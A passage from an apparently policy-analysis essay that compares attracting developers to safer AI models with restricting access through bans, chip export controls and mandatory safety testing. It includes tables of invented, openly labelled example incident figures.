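Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move dangerous activity instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model or chip legally will turn to smugglers, foreign providers or software on their own machines, where fewer people can watch them.

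The evidence for this is weaker than the argument:

- **Smuggling.** The $160 million case shows that some buyers evaded the controls. It doesn't show how many gave up, and those who gave up are the benefit that the claim leaves out.
- **Prohibited tools at work.** In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. The figure includes mere suspicion, and Gomes gives no comparison with organisations that had no ban. If the tool is a hosted chatbot, the employer may not see the use, but the provider can.
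- **Growth of open models.** Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. But developers could download them freely, so restriction can't explain most of the growth.

Chip controls encouraged Chinese labs to rent computers in other countries, which made their work harder to see than if they had bought the chips directly. But the United States can put more pressure on a data centre in Malaysia than on one in China, and it has now done so. The labs may next switch to Chinese-made chips, which American export rules can't easily restrict.

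Hugging Face's switch to a model on its own machines supports Gomes's claim, although a provider's refusals, rather than a law, caused the switch. Researchers could use the June withdrawal to test the claim more broadly by comparing foreign and American developers' use of open-weight models before, during and after the order, and checking whether any change lasted.

MacCarthy accepts that banned models would go underground but sees this as a benefit, because ordinary companies wouldn't look for them on the dark web. Removing the models from Hugging Face and the large cloud services would also make them harder for others to find. The argument is persuasive for ordinary firms and casual misusers, but a ban could stop determined attackers only if it came before publication.

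Gomes would rather build controls into the chips. A protected processor could record large training runs, check in regularly with an authority, and prove how much computing power a run had used without revealing anything else about it. His proposal would also tie the most capable models to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copies. Such a system might help governments supervise rival labs, but it would do little about small stripped models, which run on chips that already exist.

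### What each approach can do, group by group

| Group | Attraction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developers | Can change which model they choose, mainly through price, quality and convenience | Can remove options, but at a cost to many harmless users |
| Careless firms | Safe defaults help because they require no effort | Testing can improve the model, but not the way a firm deploys it |
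| Deliberate misusers | Reaches only casual ones | Can delay access to new abilities, but can't recall downloaded models |
| Rival states | Almost no effect | Chip controls can slow them, but can't make them careful |

Attraction has its clearest advantage over restriction with ordinary developers, because a ban would disrupt their harmless projects. Most of them do not want to cause harm, so a cheap model with unobtrusive safeguards can improve their applications without anyone having to inspect them.

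Attraction works less well on careless firms, because they may never compare models' safety. A minimum standard for models would give these firms' customers some protection, but a firm could still switch off the filters or give an agent access to files it doesn't need. Regulators would also have to set rules for the finished application, such as requiring spending limits or human approval for large payments.

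Chip controls can delay deliberate misusers from getting a new AI ability, and limiting a model's release can keep that ability from the public while defenders prepare. Neither measure helps once someone has published the model's weights.

Rival states are the one group against which chip controls have no obvious substitute. A government can train models for its army or secret police without caring what foreign developers prefer. Chip controls may limit how powerful those models become, but they don't reward a lab for making its models safer. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it still faces the same chip limits as a lab that didn't take that step.

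The United States could offer chip licences to labs that pass safety tests. It has already attached conditions to chip sales. Gomes notes an August 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they paid the US government 15% of the revenue. But safety conditions would satisfy only people who worry mainly about misuse, because anyone who fears the Chinese state's own use of AI, as Amodei does, would see more chips as the danger.

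### Where they help each other

Mandatory testing can make attraction work better by giving developers the comparable safety results that model cards lack.

Testing also sets a minimum level of safety for developers who never read the results. In the worked example at the start, deployments without the safer model's safeguards caused 2 incidents per 100. Suppose testing improves the weaker models enough to reduce that to 1.5, which is also an invented figure.

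| Incidents from ordinary deployments | Safer model at 30% | Safer model at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No mandatory testing | 173 | 155 |
| Mandatory testing | 132 | 120 |

Testing and the larger market share together prevent 53 incidents. With testing in place, the larger share prevents 12 incidents instead of 18, because testing has already made the models that developers abandon less dangerous.

Testing could also give providers a reason to invest in lasting safeguards, which developers rarely pay for. Some critics call tests of open-weight models pointless because anyone can remove the guardrails afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove them from closed models too. This reply is incomplete because the provider of a hosted model can monitor attempts and block the methods used. A better answer is to require every provider to test its open-weight model after training it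 as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A country with a large market can encourage foreign providers to take part. MacCarthy would make access to the American market depend on passing the tests, which would also give the United States leverage in safety talks with China. Like Amodei, he thinks effective controls need Chinese cooperation. Some cooperation may be possible, since Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own limits on exporting open-weight models. Uren also expects the government to worry as these models become more capable of causing harm.

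### Where they conflict

Restriction can undermine attraction when it applies only to the safer models. The White House framework may do this by reviewing closed models and exempting open-weight ones. Two specialists told Axios that this could help Chinese competitors. As MacCarthy describes the exemption, Meta could have put a closed version of its Muse Spark model through government review and then published the next version's weights without review.

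The June withdrawal created the same problem more suddenly. In the worked example, if such limits reduced the safer model's share from 30% to 15%, ordinary incidents would rise from 173 to about 187. The limits would have to prevent at least 14 other incidents to be worthwhile. Stopping three of the 20 deliberate misusers would be enough, but only if those three couldn't switch to another model.

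If Chinese open-weight models were banned, some developers would move to hosted American models with stronger safeguards, which would reduce harm. Others might secretly keep an old Chinese model, and would then be unlikely to ask for help with security problems or install updates. Security teams could also lose tools they need, since powerful American open-weight alternatives were still scarce in July.

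Governments can avoid some of these conflicts by applying the same tests to open and closed models and giving developers time to replace a model that fails. In an emergency, there may not be time for a long transition, but a government could still let verified hospitals and security teams keep access while it investigates, so that they don't have to switch to an untested model.
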